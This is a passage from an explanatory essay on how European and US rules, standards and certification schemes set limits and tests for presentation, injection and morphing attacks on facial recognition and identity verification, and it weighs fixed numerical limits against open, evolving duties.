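Europol, the EU's police agency, made recommendations to police forces in its 2025 report on presentation attacks, but it cannot order national forces to follow them. Advice may suit the police better than it suits banks, because the police investigate these attacks as well as using facial recognition themselves. An officer may need to know whether a suspect really unlocked a phone, or whether somebody used a photograph to open an account in the suspect's name. A product test cannot establish this, and neither the AI Act nor the identity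 rules require investigators to check.

### Fixed limits and open wording

The table sets these rules beside the Council of Europe's sentence.

| Rule | Who is bound | Attacks named | Limit or test | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe guidelines, 2021 | Nobody strictly; addressed to organisations using facial recognition | Presentation and morphing | None | Data-protection authorities, indirectly | No penalty of their own |
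| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Neither | "Appropriate" level | Provider or outside assessor, then national authorities | Fines, warnings or other measures |
| eIDAS with ETSI TS 119 461 | Qualified trust service providers, from August 2027 | Presentation and injection; morphs in a recommendation | Provider's own goals; laboratory tests every two years | Accredited laboratories and assessors | No qualified certificates by that method |
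| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Federal agencies and their identity providers | Presentation and injection | Under 7% of impostor attacks accepted; no limit for injection | Independent testers and the agency | Agency may accept a documented deviation |
| FIDO certification | Vendors that apply | Presentation | Fixed limits | Accredited laboratories | No certificate |
| Europol report, 2025 | Nobody; advice to police | Presentation | None | Nobody | None |

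A fixed limit is easy to check. If one kind of attack fails 42 times in a row, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than 7 per cent of the time. An agency can write the limit into a contract, and a supplier knows what it has to achieve.

But the 7 per cent limit means little without the list of attacks used in testing, since even the best algorithms in NIST's 2023 test did far worse on some kinds of attack than on photographs. A laboratory that leaves out difficult attacks can certify almost any competent product. The limit is checkable only in that two people who try the same attacks can agree on whether a product meets it.

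A limit can also become too lenient or too strict over time. A limit of 7 per cent is already generous for a product like Paravision's, and a supplier that has reached 6 per cent has no legal reason to improve further. If a new type of mask fooled every detector, the same limit could become impossible to meet, and agencies would have to accept deviations. Revising a limit has drawbacks too, as the changed thresholds in the DHS tests showed.

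The Council of Europe calls for measures that evolve with the threat. This open wording will still make sense when every current detector is obsolete, but an operator can always claim to have met it. A regulator would first have to establish what an adequate defence was at the time, probably with the help of competing experts, and then whether the operator fell short.

ETSI's method, in which the provider sets a goal and a laboratory tests the system against it every two years, looks like the best compromise so far. It requires an outsider to attack the system regularly, which neither a numerical threshold nor a general duty does alone. Its weakness is that the provider chooses the goal. The EU could fix that by keeping the general duty in the regulation and publishing a minimum goal for each kind of attack in an annex, which officials would revise after every round of tests.

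The Commission's regulation refers only to the February 2025 version of ETSI's text. If ETSI makes morph detection compulsory in a later version, eIDAS will not require providers to use it until the Commission updates the reference. The Commission has said it should review the regulation to keep up with new standards, but it has set no date.

A numerical limit is harder to set for morphs. Single-image detectors do much worse on morphs from unfamiliar software, so a limit on missed morphs could be easy or impossible to meet, depending on who chose the software. For now, a duty to test with the ISO/IEC method and disclose the results for each kind of morph would be more useful, since a border agency could at least see what its detector misses. A rule like Germany's, which specifies where the photograph must come from, is a simpler option for passport offices. It needs no error rate, and an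 inspector can check most of it by looking at the office's camera and upload records.
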